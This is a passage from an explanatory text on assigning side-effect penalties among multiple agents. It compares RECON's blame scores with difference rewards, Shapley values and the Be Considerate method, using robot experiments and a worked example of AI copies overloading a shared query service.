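4. The program divides the joint penalty according to how much each robot could have reduced it.
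5. Each robot plans again, putting its task first and its individual penalty second.

If R is the joint penalty, R_max the highest possible one, and R_i the lowest that robot i could have brought about, the robot's blame score and charge are

b_i = ½ (R_max + R − R_i), charge_i = R × b_i / Σ b_j,

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The charges always add up to R, so RECON doesn't double count.

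Suppose three robots share a corridor, the joint penalty is 6 and the maximum is 10. Two robots carry large shelves, and either could have lowered the penalty to 2 by carrying a small one. The third already carries a small shelf and can't lower the penalty. The scores are 7, 7 and 5, and the robots' shares of the penalty are about 2.2, 2.2 and 1.6. The third robot is still penalized because every score includes half the maximum penalty, so the method can over-deter robots that have no better option.

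The researchers tested RECON in three simulated settings. Underwater robots could damage coral if several carried chemical samples past it, kitchen robots had to keep food away from garbage bins, and warehouse robots could block corridors that people use. In all three settings, RECON lowered the joint penalty more than the other methods, even when only half the robots changed their plans. With 100 robots, the calculation took about 12 minutes for the warehouse and almost three and a half hours for the kitchen.

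They also ran two real robots on a map where some harm was unavoidable. Robots that ignored side effects were in harmful states 40% of the time, and a version of RECON reduced this to 10%. It also learned to predict penalties in new situations, because penalties based on the original plans don't cover harm that the revised plans might cause.

#### Difference rewards and Shapley values

RECON is an alternative to two older ways of dividing a team's result among its agents. A *difference reward* compares the result with and without one agent, which is the marginal charge described at the start of this section. In the test with two real robots, an adapted difference reward left them in harmful states 39% of the time, hardly better than ignoring side effects. A *Shapley value* is the average of what an agent adds when the agents join one at a time, taken over every possible order.

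The three methods give very different answers for the query service. Suppose 3,000 of the 5,000 copies send a query in the same minute, so the human readers lose 10,000 units.

| Method | Charge to a copy that queries | Charge to an idle copy | Sum of charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RECON | 2 | 2 | 10,000 |
| Shapley value | 3.33 | 0 | 10,000 |

No copy could have prevented the overload alone, so RECON gives them all the same blame score, including the idle ones. The resulting penalties account for the whole harm but give no copy a reason to stop. This problem doesn't arise in the published experiments because each additional robot raised the joint penalty a little.

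The Shapley value assigns a share of the 10,000 only to the copies that sent a query. In a random order, each of these 3,000 copies has a 1 in 3,000 chance of being the one that pushes the service over its limit, so each copy's share is 10,000/3,000, or about 3.33. Checking every combination of agents takes far too much computation for large teams whose members differ, but identical copies doing the same thing must have equal shares, so the developer can divide the total by the number of copies that sent a query.

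Shapley charges are too low when the service is barely over its limit. With 1,001 queries, the charge is about 10 units per copy. A copy whose answer is worth 15 units would keep querying, although stopping would lose its user only those 15 and spare the readers a loss of 10,000. The charge is too high for a copy that joins 2,999 others, because that copy adds no harm. Overcharging matters less when the developer chooses a policy for all the copies at once.

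#### What the central monitor has to know

RECON's monitor needs the joint penalty for every situation, each robot's current action, and the alternatives each robot had. A warehouse operator may have all this information. An AI company may have logs of its own copies, but usually not of its competitors' agents. A universalized penalty needs a model of what happens when all copies follow the policy, and the developer can calculate the penalty before release without monitoring any agents.

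A penalty based only on a company's own copies may ignore what others are doing. Suppose one company's copies send a service 800 queries a minute and a rival's send 400. Each company finds that its own copies would stay below the service's limit of 1,000 even if they all acted alike, so neither penalty deters anything, and the service fails. A monitor run by the service would count all 1,200 queries. The companies could also avoid the failure by including each other's expected traffic in their simulations.

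### Rewarding agents for how others fare

The *Be Considerate* method, by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, rewards an agent for its own task and for what others can still achieve, with a separate weight on each. Designers don't have to divide a joint penalty among the agents or know what every other agent is doing.

If the calculation treats the other copies as a fixed part of the world, it misses the same harms as any marginal penalty. If the developer instead calculates the prospects of the query service's human readers when every copy acts alike, each copy's reward includes the readers' full loss of 10,000. That deters the agent too strongly unless the weight on others is about 1/N of the weight on the agent's own task.

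The RECON researchers adapted this method for several robots acting at once, replacing other people's prospects with shares of a joint penalty. Their two real robots were then in harmful states 47% of the time, slightly more than when the robots ignored side effects. The researchers attribute this to the joint penalty being smaller with fewer robots, which makes each robot less cautious. Because the penalty was different, the result is weak evidence against the original method, but it shows that a fixed weight on others can be too low for a small team even if it works for a large one.
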